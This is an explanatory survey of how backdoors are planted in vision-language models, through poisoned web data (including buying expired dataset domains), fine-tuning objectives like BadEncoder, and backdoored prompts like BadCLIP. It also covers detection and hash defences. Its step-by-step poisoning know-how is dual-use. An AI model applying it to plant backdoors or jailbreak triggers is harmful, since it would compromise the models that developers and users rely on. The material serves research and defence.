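# Planting backdoors in pre-trained vision-language models by fine-tuning or editing, and what it costs

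## What image-text models are, and what a backdoor in one does

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that learns from images and text together. There are two main kinds. A CLIP-type encoder, named after a model OpenAI released in 2021, measures how well a caption fits a picture, which makes it useful for sorting and searching images. A text-generating VLM takes a picture and a question and writes an answer. A backdoor in either kind is a hidden response planted by an attacker. The model behaves normally until a chosen signal, the trigger, appears in its input, and then it gives an output the attacker picked in advance.

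Backdoors began in plain image classifiers. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) trained traffic-sign detectors that labelled more than 90% of stop signs with a small sticker as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on ordinary signs stayed within three percentage points of that of a detector without the backdoor.

### How a CLIP-type encoder classifies a picture

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the original CLIP on 400 million image-caption pairs from the web. CLIP has two networks, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow of length one. The closeness of two embeddings is measured by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the arrows point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Training used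 batches of 32,768 pairs, so each image in a batch had one matching caption and 32,767 that belonged to other images. At each step, this method, called contrastive training, adjusts both networks to raise the similarity of matching pairs and lower that of mismatched pairs.

Nothing in it contains a list of categories, so the user supplies one at the time of use. To tell dogs from bananas, the user writes "A photo of a dog." and "A photo of a banana.", computes an embedding for each caption and for the picture, and takes the caption whose embedding lies closest. Researchers call this zero-shot classification, because the encoder has seen no labelled examples for the task. To get probabilities, one multiplies each similarity by a constant, which Radford and colleagues let the training set but capped at 100, and puts the results through an exponential:

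P(dog) = exp(100 × s_dog) / [exp(100 × s_dog) + exp(100 × s_banana)]

An invented example shows what a trigger does to this calculation. In *CLIPScore*, Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021) generally saw similarities of only about 0 to 0.4 between real pictures and captions. Their version of CLIP has 512 numbers per embedding, but three are enough here. Let the "dog" caption be (1, 0, 0) and the "banana" caption (0, 1, 0), and let the third number stand for everything in a picture that neither caption mentions. The similarities are then the first two numbers of the picture's embedding.

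| Input | Encoder | Picture's embedding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of a dog | unaltered or backdoored | (0.27, 0.18, 0.946) | dog, 99.99% |
| Same photo with a sticker | unaltered | (0.26, 0.18, 0.949) | dog, 99.97% |
| Same photo with a sticker | backdoored | (0.22, 0.27, 0.937) | banana, 99.3% |

The sticker makes little difference in the unaltered encoder, but in the backdoored one it rotates the image embedding by about six degrees. That is enough to produce a confident wrong answer, because the factor of 100 turns a similarity gap of 0.05 into near-certainty. A high confidence score is therefore no sign that the encoder is sound. The caption embeddings are unchanged in this example; the attacker changed only how the image network responds to the sticker.

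### The three parts of a text-generating VLM

Developers often reuse the image half of a CLIP-type encoder as the first part of a text-generating VLM. The second part is a projector, a small network that converts image embeddings into inputs for the third part, a language model. In LLaVA-1.5, an open model often tested in backdoor research, the encoder divides the picture into a 24-by-24 grid of patches and produces an embedding of 1,024 numbers for each. The projector converts each embedding into 4,096 numbers, the format in which the language model receives words. The language model then takes the 576 converted patches together with the question and generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The projector has about 21 million weights, based on the layer sizes in *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), compared with 7 billion in the language model.

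Training usually changes some of these parts more than others. *From Drop-off to Recovery* (2026) describes two stages for LLaVA-1.5. The first trains only the projector, on 558,000 image-caption pairs. The second trains the projector and the language model on 665,000 examples of questions and instructions with answers. The encoder is frozen in both stages, meaning its weights do not change.

That is usual but not required. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes how the developers of Qwen2.5-VL, another common test subject, first trained its encoder as in CLIP and then trained all three parts together. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar joint stage. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) reports that experiments on whether freezing helps have given mixed results, and *A Survey of State of the Art Large Vision Language Models* (2025) notes that some newer models have essentially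 no separate projector.

The choice of which parts to train matters because a backdoor must be in weights that somebody changed. The LLaVA recipe keeps the encoder frozen, so poisoned fine-tuning data can alter the projector and the language model but cannot alter the encoder. If the encoder already carries a backdoor, freezing it also means that later training won't change the backdoored weights.

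### Pre-training, fine-tuning, LoRA and editing

Pre-training builds a model from random weights and is by far the most expensive step. The largest of Radford and colleagues' encoders of the vision-transformer type took 12 days on 256 graphics processors. That comes to about 74,000 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for one hour. (The unit allows a fair comparison only between processors of the same type.)

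Fine-tuning continues training an existing model on a much smaller dataset. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark that compares twelve data-poisoning attacks on LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, sampled about 20,000 clean examples, compared with the 400 million used to pre-train CLIP.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a form of fine-tuning that trains far fewer weights. It keeps each original weight matrix fixed and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix holds a million weights, while two thin ones, 1,000 by 16 and 16 by 1,000, hold 32,000 in total. In *OliveGemma* (2026), a food-recognition model built on a VLM of 3 billion weights, the added matrices held 23.75 million weights, or 0.78% of the whole, in a file of about 90 megabytes. People can share a file of that size separately from the model it modifies, so an attacker can publish a backdoored LoRA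 file instead of a whole model.

Model editing changes a finished model without a training run. Someone calculates which weights to change, or what structure to add, and makes those changes directly.

### Triggers, targets and measures

The trigger may be a small patch on the picture, a faint pattern across all of it, a word in the question, or a combination of these. *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* (Zhong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a mismatch between the picture and the question, such as the word "red" in a question about a white curtain.

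The target is the label, text or behaviour that the trigger is meant to produce. For a CLIP-type encoder it is normally a label such as "banana". Text-generating VLMs allow more kinds of target, and *BackdoorVLM* covers five: a fixed refusal, an extra sentence after an otherwise normal answer, compliance with harmful requests (a jailbreak), the replacement of one concept with another, and a description of an entirely different picture. Attackers usually fix the target when they plant the backdoor, but *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (2026) proposes a backdoor whose target the attacker can choose at the time of use.

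The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the target. This number can be very misleading on its own, because a model may give the target for reasons unrelated to the trigger. In the jailbreak tests in *BackdoorVLM*, the unmodified LLaVA-1.5 already showed the target behaviour on 35.6% of requests. After fine-tuning with a small image patch as the trigger, the rate was 32.3% with the patch and 26.1% without it. The patch added only about six points, and even with it the model complied less often than before fine-tuning. A text trigger clearly worked under the same conditions, with rates of 99.7% with the trigger and 0.0% without it. The rate without the trigger also affects concealment, because users will notice the target if it appears on ordinary inputs.

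Clean accuracy is the model's performance on inputs without the trigger. The benchmark compares its backdoored models with the original ones. For LLaVA-1.5, the captioning score rose from 106.1 to about 126, while the question-answering score fell from 76.7 to about 75. Neither change is good evidence of the backdoor's effect, because fine-tuning can change the scores without a backdoor. The benchmark attributes jumps in the captioning score to changes in the style and format of the answers after fine-tuning, and the 20,000 clean examples could well account for most of the small question-answering loss too. A model fine-tuned on those clean examples alone would be a better baseline.

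The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered. Rates from different kinds of training are hard to compare directly. In *BackdoorVLM*, a rate of 1% means roughly 200 examples. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, planted backdoors during the pre-training of CLIP models at a rate of only 0.01%, but this came to 300 examples because their dataset had 3 million. The count may matter more to an attacker who has to make the examples, and the percentage may matter more to one who has to get them past a filter.

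### Backdoors and adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation also makes a model err on a doctored picture, but it requires no change to the model. The attacker searches for a slight change to the pixels that exploits an existing weakness; Gu and colleagues compare such inputs to bugs in a non-malicious model. With a backdoor, the attacker chooses a signal, such as a yellow sticker, and changes the model until it responds to that signal. One can tell the two apart by trying the doctored picture on an unaltered copy of the model, where an adversarial perturbation will still work but a backdoor trigger should do nothing.

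The literature uses these terms more loosely. Zhong and colleagues mention AnyDoor as a "test-time backdoor", although it adds perturbations to the input while the model is in use. By the check above it is an adversarial attack, and *BackdoorVLM* likewise treats such attacks as closer to adversarial ones. The distinction matters in practice because a defence against one may not help against the other. Gu and colleagues expected backdoors to remain possible even if adversarial inputs were solved, reasoning that neural networks are meant to recognise particular properties of an input and respond to them differently.

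Targeted poisoning is another attack similar to a backdoor. It changes the model through its training data, but only so that one specific picture gets the wrong label. The attacker has no trigger to put on other pictures.

### Three attackers

An attacker's options depend mostly on which stage of a model's production they can reach. The least powerful attacker can only supply some of the training data. In the scenario of *CBV* (2026), this attacker puts a poisoned dataset in a public repository without knowing the design of the victim's model or the training procedure, and relies on somebody downloading the data. The victim runs and pays for the training. The attacker pays to prepare the examples, which can also take some computing. Zhong and colleagues used image-segmentation and image-editing models to make part of theirs.

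An attacker who runs the fine-tuning needs a copy of the pre-trained model, the processors to train it, and a way to get the result to users, such as a model repository or a contract to train a model on a client's behalf. In return this attacker can rewrite the training objective. In the notation of *BackdoorVLM*, the quantity that training minimises is

total loss = (loss on clean examples) + λ × (loss on triggered examples).

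An attacker who only supplies data has to accept λ = 1 and the same loss function for both terms. An attacker who runs the training can choose how much weight to give the triggered examples, or add terms that keep the model's ordinary answers close to what they were. This doesn't require the original training data, and *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) presents two attacks of this type, TrojVLM and VLOOD, that work without it. The attacker pays for the fine-tuning, but the original developer has already paid for the pre-training.

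The third attacker alters the finished model before release. This attacker needs write access to the weights and a way to get the model to users, but no training run and, in principle, no poisoned examples. Gu and colleagues listed setting the parameters by hand as something a malicious trainer might do. The attacker must calculate the change and check that the model still works on clean inputs.

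Published experiments do not always fit under one of these headings, since in a laboratory the same team prepares the data, runs the training and tests the result. The information a method uses determines where it belongs. Zhong and colleagues complain that many earlier attacks on VLMs assume access to the victim's vision encoder or a custom loss function. An attack that changes only the data but needs the victim's encoder to design the trigger requires more access than an outsider with a dataset would normally have.

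## Backdoors learned from web data during pre-training

The first backdoors in CLIP-type encoders came from poisoned pre-training data, and they are the baseline for judging attacks on finished models. The attacker can only add some pictures and captions to the web collections that developers train on, and can't check the result before somebody releases the model.

### Three hundred pictures in three million

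In 2021 Carlini and Terzis trained CLIP models from scratch on Conceptual Captions (CC3M), a collection of about 3 million captioned web images. The image encoder was a ResNet-50, a widely used image network. Their trigger was a checkerboard patch of 16 by 16 pixels in the upper left corner of a 224 by 224 image, covering about half a percent of its area.

They put the patch on many different photos and paired each with a caption from the dataset that named the target class. Some captions fitted the class badly, since a search for "basketball" also finds descriptions of basketball hoops, but most were good enough.

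With 300 such examples, a poisoning rate of 0.01%, the zero-shot classifier assigned the target class to about half of the triggered pictures. Random guessing among the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the standard set of labelled photographs used for the test, would do so for 0.1% of them. None of the poisoned models had significantly lower accuracy on ordinary pictures. Training runs differ by chance, so Carlini and Terzis trained 32 models for each poisoning rate they tried, which took nearly 10,000 GPU-hours. Earlier attacks that left the labels correct had needed to poison about 1% of an ordinary classifier's training data, a hundred times the rate used here.

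The 50% figure applies only to zero-shot use. Many developers instead train a small classifier on the embeddings, and Carlini and Terzis found that a backdoor could work in the zero-shot classifier but fail in a classifier trained this way. They left the reason as an open question.

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, repeated the experiment at the same poisoning rate and got a success rate of 100% instead of 50%. Several differences could explain this. Their poisoned captions followed the templates used in zero-shot classification ("a photo of a banana"), so the model trained on almost the same wording that the test used. They also used a different optimiser, a single target class, and only the 2.3 million pairs whose links still worked. The encoder type also mattered. For a vision transformer, they used ten times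 the poisoning rate, 0.1%, to reach 99.8%.

### Why the captions have to vary

When an attacker mislabels a picture in an ordinary classifier's training data, the model can fit the example only by connecting the picture with the wrong label. Contrastive training can fit a mismatched picture and caption in two ways. If a patched photo of a dog has a caption about a banana, training can make their embeddings more similar by moving the picture's towards the caption's or the caption's towards the picture's. Carlini and Terzis wanted the backdoor in the image encoder, and only moving the picture's embedding puts it there.

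If all 300 poisoned pictures had the same caption, training could fit them by moving that one caption's embedding. The patch would then do little when a user wrote a different caption about bananas. With many different captions, the text encoder would have to move each caption's embedding, while the image encoder could fit all the examples by learning to embed any picture with the patch close to captions about bananas. Carlini and Terzis argue that changing the image encoder this way is simpler, so training will tend to do it. The photos also have to vary, because if they all showed dogs, the encoder could learn to associate bananas with dogs instead of with the patch.

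The embeddings show that the image encoder learned to respond to the patch. In a model trained with 0.01% of its data poisoned, two unrelated pictures normally had a cosine similarity of about 0.1. Adding the patch to both raised the average to 0.78, so the patch had largely displaced the pictures' own content in the embeddings. Carlini and Terzis also found that the probability of the classifier giving two pictures the same label rises roughly exponentially as their embeddings get closer.

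The shared patch alone can't account for the similarity of 0.78 between triggered pictures. When the poisoned set had only 75 examples, with the patch in a random place in each, the attacks failed and the patch had almost no effect on similarity. The 0.78 measures how close triggered pictures are to each other, but they could be close together without being close to the target caption. The 50% success rate is the evidence that they are also close to the caption.

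### Dataset size, model size and patch size

Carlini and Terzis used this similarity measure for their remaining tests because it varies less between training runs than the success rate does, which let them train eight models per setting instead of 32. Their score is roughly the number of standard deviations by which the similarity of triggered pictures exceeds that of ordinary ones, and it tracks the success rate only indirectly.

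They kept the number of poisoned examples at 300 and varied the dataset from 50,000 pairs to 3 million. The score hardly changed, although the poisoning rate fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75 examples, the score was stable up to a million pairs, then dropped at two and three million. So the number of examples seems to matter more than their share, up to a point. The experiment doesn't show where that point lies for a dataset the size of the original CLIP's, in which 300 examples would be less than one in a million, because they lacked the resources to enlarge the dataset.

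Larger models were easier to backdoor. An encoder with 1 million weights never learned the backdoor. At 5 million weights, scores ranged from 0.3 to 5.4 across runs, and at 30 million every run scored between 5.1 and 5.9. Still larger encoders would probably be at least as vulnerable, but size alone is not a reliable guide because the network's design can change too, as it did in the vision transformer tested by Huang and colleagues.

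Patches of 2 by 2 pixels did not work. The attack began to succeed at 4 by 4 and improved up to 16 by 16, but larger patches brought no clear gain. Putting the patch in the same corner every time worked better when the attacker had fewer than about 300 examples, but with more examples, random positions gave a much stronger backdoor, which also worked wherever the patch appeared in a new picture.

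Carlini and Terzis also report a targeted poisoning attack that succeeded with only three poisoned examples out of 3 million. The attacker chose one picture and added copies of it with captions of the wrong class, and the model then misclassified that picture in 40% of trials. Targeted poisoning takes far fewer examples than a backdoor because the encoder only has to memorise one image, rather than learn a rule that holds for images it has never seen.

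### Triggers in the text

Since training can move either embedding, an attacker can also target the text encoder. *ToxicTextCLIP* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) did this with a trigger in a search query. When a user types a description, the encoder ranks pictures by how well they match it. With the backdoor, any query that contains the trigger should bring up pictures of the attacker's chosen class, in this case boats.

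The poisoned examples reverse the method used for the image patch. Every picture shows a boat, while the captions describe many other things and share only the trigger, so training links the trigger with boats. One version used a rare made-up word as the trigger, and the other used a short sentence asking for high-quality results.

Most of the method consists of choosing and rewriting captions. Yao and colleagues use a public CLIP model to separate the words that name a caption's subject from those that describe the background. They keep captions whose background suits the subject, and use a second network to write similar ones. For comparison, they add the trigger to captions picked at random.

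The experiments used models with a ResNet-50 encoder, trained on a million image-caption pairs from CC3M and on a million from YFCC, a noisier collection. Hit@1 measures how often a picture of a boat ranked first for a query containing the trigger.

| Trigger and training data | Random captions | Chosen and rewritten captions |
|---|---|---|
| Word, CC3M | 72.13% | 92.66% |
| Sentence, CC3M | 64.41% | 98.68% |
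| Word, YFCC | 50.47% | 70.62% |
| Sentence, YFCC | 67.04% | 79.10% |

Without an attack the figure was 0.38%, so the random captions accounted for most of the increase. The elaborate selection added 12 to 34 percentage points. The word trigger needed only 20 boat photos with five captions each, or 100 pairs in a million, the same 0.01% as in Carlini and Terzis's experiment. The results are not otherwise comparable, because Hit@1 measures search, and ranking any one of several boat pictures first is a different task from choosing one label out of 1,000.

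The paper's other headline figure, 95.83%, belongs to targeted poisoning. It means that 23 of 24 chosen pictures received the wrong label.

Unlike an image patch, a text trigger works only if someone types it. To mislead other people's searches, an attacker would need a phrase those people already use, but a common phrase is harder to turn into a trigger because thousands of unpoisoned captions also contain it. A made-up word avoids this problem, but only the attacker, or software the attacker controls, is likely to enter it.

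### An unintentional backdoor in CC3M

In all these experiments, researchers poisoned the data on purpose. Huang and colleagues used their own method for finding poisoned pictures to look for something similar in the original CC3M data.

The method relies on a backdoored encoder placing the embeddings of triggered pictures in a small group, far from those of other pictures. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a random batch of 2,048 pictures contains on average only 0.2 poisoned ones. When the method compares a triggered picture with such a batch, the rest of its group is usually missing, so its nearest neighbours are ordinary pictures that are far away. A clean picture of a dog, by contrast, normally has other animals close by.

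To turn this into a score, one measures the distance d from a picture to its 16th-nearest neighbour in the batch. A large distance is suspicious in itself, but some innocent subjects are rare as well. The simplified local outlier factor therefore divides the picture's distance by the same distance for each of its neighbours, and averages the results:

score = average of d(picture) / d(neighbour) over its 16 nearest neighbours

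If a picture has a distance of 0.9 and its neighbours have distances of about 0.45, its score is about 2, meaning it is twice as isolated as they are. A picture of a rare but ordinary subject scores about 1, because its neighbours are equally spread out. A more elaborate version, dimensionality-aware outlier detection, raises each ratio to a power that depends on how the data are spread near that neighbour. The two methods performed almost identically on the ResNet-50.

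For the patch trigger, a poisoned picture scored higher than a clean one in 99.86% of random comparisons. A threshold low enough to catch 95% of the poisoned pictures also flagged 0.25% of the clean ones. Because clean pictures are far more common, this comes to about 5,750 false alarms for some 220 poisoned pictures found in 2.3 million pairs. These false alarms do little harm, because a web dataset has pictures to spare. When Huang and colleagues removed the highest-scoring 10% and trained a new model on the rest, the patch's success rate fell from 100% to 0%, while ordinary accuracy fell from 17.0% to 16.2%. Removing 1% was also enough to stop the patch from working.

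The scan reportedly takes 15 minutes on four A100 processors, or one GPU-hour. But it needs embeddings from a model already trained on the suspect data, which takes about 100 GPU-hours, and producing a clean encoder then requires another training run. The scan can also miss poisoned pictures when the patch appears only on pictures whose captions already name the target. In that case, a vision transformer's embeddings gave the poisoned picture the higher score in only about 71% of comparisons, compared with 97% for the ResNet-50's. Huang and colleagues suggest scanning with a ResNet-50 even if the final model will be of another type.

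They then ranked the original CC3M pictures by score and looked through the highest-ranked ones. Many were useless, such as placeholders for images that were no longer available. Others were near-copies of a birthday cake picture, all with the caption "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon." The dataset contained 798 of these (about 0.03% of the total), more than twice the number of poisoned examples Carlini and Terzis had needed.

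Huang and colleagues tested whether models had learned the cake as a trigger by searching for a pattern that would pull any picture's embedding towards that caption. The resulting pattern succeeded on 92.38% of ImageNet test pictures with their own CC3M model, and on 98.92% with a ResNet-50 model released by OpenCLIP, an open-source project that reproduces CLIP. The second model was trained on a different collection, CC12M, so its connection with the 798 pictures counted in CC3M is only inferred.

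A search like this can also produce an adversarial perturbation instead of recovering a trigger. To check for this, Huang and colleagues ran the same search with a great white shark as the target, and the two patterns it found reached only 45.37% and 13.09%. This is some evidence that the cake pattern is a real trigger, but the comparison was not quite fair, because the cake search started from a picture of the cake while the shark searches started from random values. Part of the effect could also occur without a backdoor, since a picture with a birthday cake pasted over it resembles a birthday cake. A better control would be to train a second model without the 798 pictures and try the same pattern on it.

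Even if the result is correct, it is not evidence of an attack, because the cake's caption describes the cake and an attacker would connect the trigger with something unrelated. Repeated stock images are enough to explain it. The find is still relevant to whether an attack could go unnoticed, since hundreds of near-identical pictures with one caption had remained in a popular dataset for years. Exact duplicates are easier to remove automatically, but Carlini and Terzis point out that slight changes to each copy defeat such filters.

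### How an outsider could alter a dataset

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes a cheap way for an attacker to get poisoned pictures into the training data without guessing which pages a crawler will visit. Large image datasets are usually published as lists of web addresses with captions, because storing and distributing the pictures themselves would be costly and legally risky. Everyone who uses the list has to download the pictures again. By then some of the domains may have expired, and anyone can buy them and put different pictures at the old addresses. The paper calls this split-view poisoning, because later users get different pictures from the ones the maintainers saw.

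At July 2023 prices, $60 a year was enough to control at least 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two of the largest public datasets at the time. The table gives the minimum share of each dataset that $1,000 would have bought and the equivalent number of images, calculated from the dataset's size.

| Dataset | Image-caption pairs | Share for $1,000 | Images | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
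| CC3M | 3.3 million | 0.08% | about 2,600 | at least 29 |
| LAION-400M | 408 million | 0.05% | about 200,000 | at least 10 |
| COYO-700M | 747 million | 0.10% | about 750,000 | at least 5 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2.3 billion | 0.01% | about 230,000 | at least 7 |

Carlini and colleagues estimated the downloads by buying six domains for each dataset and recording who requested the images. They returned an error message instead of an image, so they didn't poison any data. New datasets were also vulnerable. COYO-700M had taken nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release, the domains hosting 0.1% of its images were already for sale within the same budget.

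The buyer of a domain controls the picture but not the caption, which is fixed in the published list. This is less of an obstacle for an image trigger, because the attacker can look for available addresses whose captions mention the target and replace the pictures there. Carlini and Terzis also used captions already in the dataset. The attack in *ToxicTextCLIP* instead depends on writing new captions. Yao and colleagues assume an attacker who posts picture-caption pairs on the open web and cannot be sure that any will be collected.

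Carlini and colleagues tested the fixed-caption attack on a private copy of LAION-400M. They replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and changed the label of a chosen picture in 60% of cases. A second version made a safety filter classify a chosen picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time. Both are targeted poisoning, so they show that a few replaced pictures can influence a model trained on hundreds of millions, but not that a trigger would work at that scale. The $60 purchase would give an attacker about 40,000 pictures in LAION-400M, over a hundred times the 300 that had planted a backdoor in the CC3M models. A backdoor therefore seems likely to be feasible, though this extrapolates from a much smaller dataset.

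They also checked whether anyone had already done this by looking for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. In CC3M they found one such domain, which its new owner was using to show advertisements. LAION-400M was harder to check because about 180 million of its images had changed since release, mostly for mundane reasons. They examined a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most altered images, and found nothing malicious. This is evidence against a large-scale attack but doesn't rule out a small one, and an attacker might need only a few hundred images.

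The obvious defence is to publish a cryptographic hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, for each picture, so that users can reject any file that has changed. The researchers recommended these checks to the maintainers, who adopted them for six of the ten datasets, and the most popular download tool then added support for them. Three other datasets released after the paper first appeared still came without hashes. Checking hashes also shrinks the dataset, because it excludes pictures that have changed harmlessly, such as those a website has resized. It doesn't protect against poison that was already there when the maintainers first collected the page.

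The best recent estimate of how likely an attacker's newly posted material is to be crawled and end up in training data comes from research on text. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) considered automated comments on public web pages. In a sample from Common Crawl, a public archive that supplies much of the training data for language models, 3.4% of pages had comment sections. About 72% of inserted comments survived the conversion from web page to plain text, and 5.5% of the pages that got this far passed the usual quality filters. Multiplying these rates gives an attempt on a random page about a 0.13% chance of ending up in the training data.

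An attacker would have to try commenting on about 190,000 pages to place 250 poisoned documents, a number that earlier work found sufficient to backdoor a language model. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting. They inserted the comments into saved copies of pages rather than posting them, so their estimate does not account for moderators and spam filters that might delete comments before the crawler saves the page. They ruled out online advertisements because the crawler does not save their text.

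The 0.13% figure doesn't apply directly to CLIP-type encoders. A comment adds text to a page, while an image dataset needs captioned pictures, which are filtered differently. An equivalent estimate would require measuring how often outsiders can add captioned pictures to pages and how many of those pairs survive collection and filtering.

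## Fine-tuning a CLIP-type encoder to carry a backdoor

An attacker can download a finished encoder published by OpenAI or another developer, train it further to add a backdoor, and test the result before releasing it. This avoids having to poison web data and wait for somebody else to train on it. In the main experiments of this kind, the backdoor's success rate is usually above 98%, compared with about 50% for Carlini and Terzis's 300 poisoned pairs. Getting anyone to use the altered encoder is harder, and none of the experiments tested that.

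### The two-part objective

The attacker works with two copies of the encoder. The original, f, stays as it is. The second copy, f′, starts out identical, and training changes its weights. The attacker also needs a collection of ordinary pictures, without labels or captions, and a picture of the target, such as a banana. In its simplest form, the quantity that training minimises is

loss = −[average similarity of f′(picture with trigger) to f(target picture)] − λ × [average similarity of f′(picture) to f(picture)]

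Similarity here is cosine similarity, so training lowers the loss by pushing both averages towards 1. The first bracket, the attack term, pulls the embeddings of pictures with the trigger towards the banana embedding. The second, the preservation term, is weighted by the constant λ and keeps the embeddings of clean pictures close to where the original encoder put them. The caption embeddings don't change, so a clean picture whose embedding stays in place keeps its zero-shot label.

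The loss needs both terms. With only the attack term, f′ could minimize the loss by giving every picture the banana's embedding, with or without the trigger, and every picture would be classified as a banana. Training with only the preservation term would change nothing, because f′ already minimizes that term at the start. To satisfy both terms, f′ has to embed the same picture differently when the trigger is present.

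The method also exposes the encoder to the trigger far more often than web poisoning does. Every picture in the attacker's collection appears both with and without the trigger, so half of the training pictures carry it, compared with one in 10,000 in Carlini and Terzis's poisoning experiment.

Jia, Liu and Gong (2021), in *BadEncoder*, used an objective of this type and measured the effect of leaving out a term. For this test they trained their own small encoder on 50,000 low-resolution photos and built a classifier for ten kinds of object on top of it, with "truck" as the target. With the unaltered encoder, the classifier labelled 76.14% of clean pictures correctly and 10.38% of triggered pictures as trucks.

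| Objective | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 76.18% | 99.73% |
| Without the attack term | 76.48% | 9.48% |
| Without the preservation term | 50.08% | 9.09% |
| Without the anchor for the target picture | 75.85% | 59.15% |

BadEncoder's attack term compares triggered pictures with f′(target picture) instead of f(target picture), so training can also move the embedding of the target picture, a photo of a truck. The triggered pictures may then gather around a point that no longer represents "truck". To prevent this, BadEncoder adds an anchor term that keeps the truck photo near its original embedding. Removing the preservation term ruined both the attack and the clean accuracy, because the classifier built on the damaged encoder no longer recognised the truck photo.

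### BadEncoder: a backdoor that later classifiers inherit

Jia and colleagues consider a developer who trains a small classifier on the altered encoder's embeddings. They assume that the attacker never sees this classifier or its training data, and that the developer's training is clean. The classifier still inherits the backdoor, because its only input is the embedding. If the encoder gives a triggered photo of a horse nearly the same embedding as a photo of a truck, a classifier that labels the truck correctly will almost certainly label the horse as a truck too.

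They tried this on OpenAI's CLIP, changing the weights of the image encoder but not the text encoder. They trained it on a public collection of 50,000 small photos, going through the collection 200 times. The target was a single photo from the web, and the trigger was a white square covering about 5% of the picture, roughly ten times the area of Carlini and Terzis's patch. The table gives the results for three tasks, first with zero-shot classification and then with classifiers trained on the embeddings.

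| Task | Clean accuracy, original → altered | Target rate with trigger, original → altered |
|---|---|---|
| Objects, zero-shot | 94.60% → 92.80% | 10.08% → 99.96% |
| Traffic signs, zero-shot | 29.83% → 29.84% | 1.96% → 99.82% |
| House numbers, zero-shot | 11.73% → 11.16% | 53.55% → 100.00% |
| Objects, trained classifier | 97.09% → 96.69% | 10.00% → 99.81% |
| Traffic signs, trained classifier | 82.36% → 82.14% | 5.37% → 99.33% |
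| House numbers, trained classifier | 70.60% → 70.27% | 20.79% → 99.99% |

The zero-shot result for house numbers means little, because the original encoder barely beat chance at classifying the digits and already gave the target label to more than half of the triggered pictures. The other rows are convincing. The largest loss of clean accuracy was 1.8 percentage points, and the trained classifiers lost at most 0.4 points.

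Carlini and Terzis found that a backdoor could work in zero-shot use but fail in a trained classifier. BadEncoder worked in both. A likely reason is that it moves triggered pictures towards the embedding of a real photo, and a trained classifier learns from photo embeddings. Poisoned captions instead pull triggered pictures towards text embeddings, which in CLIP are not very close even to the embeddings of matching pictures.

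The attack's success depended heavily on the target photo. With the small encoder, Jia and colleagues tried three photos of trucks. The first gave a success rate of 99.73%, the second 11.64% and the third 0.23%, because the classifiers built on the altered encoders misclassified the second and third photos. An attacker who can't see the victim's classifier can't be sure which photo it will classify correctly, but using all three at once gave a success rate of 99.24%.

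One encoder can also carry several backdoors. Jia and colleagues planted three in the small encoder, each triggered by a square of a different colour and aimed at a different task. The backdoors had success rates between 93% and 100%.

BadEncoder needs no labels, and about 10,000 pictures were enough for the small encoder. The pictures did not have to resemble the original training data, although resemblance helped. With 10,000 photos of food, the attack's success rate was 98% for objects, 93% for traffic signs and 85% for house numbers.

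### Bai's BadCLIP: a trained prompt and an untouched encoder

In *BadCLIP*, Bai, Gao and colleagues (2023) wanted an attack that would work with only a few images. They left both of CLIP's networks unchanged and put the backdoor in the captions used for classification.

The text encoder first turns each word of a caption such as "a photo of a dog" into a vector. Prompt learning adapts CLIP to a task with little compute by replacing the vectors for "a photo of a" with trained ones, while the class name stays as it is. In the version that Bai and colleagues built on, a small two-layer network produces these vectors from the picture's embedding, so each picture gets its own set of captions.

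This gives a trigger two ways to influence the result. It shifts the picture's embedding directly, and it also shifts the captions, because the small network takes that embedding as input. Training adjusts the network and the trigger together until the picture and the caption for the target class are close. The trigger is faint noise that changes each colour value by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255.

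The objective again has two parts, but they concern labels instead of embeddings. One raises the probability of the target class for triggered images, and the other raises the probability of the correct class for clean images. The objective doesn't need a term to preserve the clean embeddings, because the encoder is fixed.

Bai and colleagues tested the attack on 11 datasets. In each, they trained on half of the classes, using 16 labelled pictures per class, and tested on both halves. For ImageNet, this means 8,000 training pictures. The averages follow, with clean prompt learning of the same type for comparison.

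| | Classes used in training | Other classes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, handwritten captions | 69.34% | 74.22% |
| Accuracy, clean prompt learning | 80.47% | 71.69% |
| Accuracy, backdoored prompts | 79.55% | 69.86% |
| Success rate, backdoored prompts | 99.52% | 99.02% |

On average, the backdoor lowered accuracy by one to two points compared with clean prompt learning, but some losses were larger. On the unseen half of a pet-breed dataset, accuracy was 84.0% with the backdoored prompts and 97.7% with clean ones, a gap that a customer testing the product would probably notice.

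Prompts trained on ImageNet also worked on the other ten datasets, with an average success rate of 99.98%, so the attacker does not need pictures from the victim's task. Even one picture per class gave success rates of 88% to 98% on the three datasets where Bai and colleagues tried it.

When trained with fixed captions instead of changing ones, the attack succeeded on 95.31% of triggered pictures from the classes used in training but on only 2.21% of those from other classes. The changing captions therefore account for most of the attack's ability to generalise.

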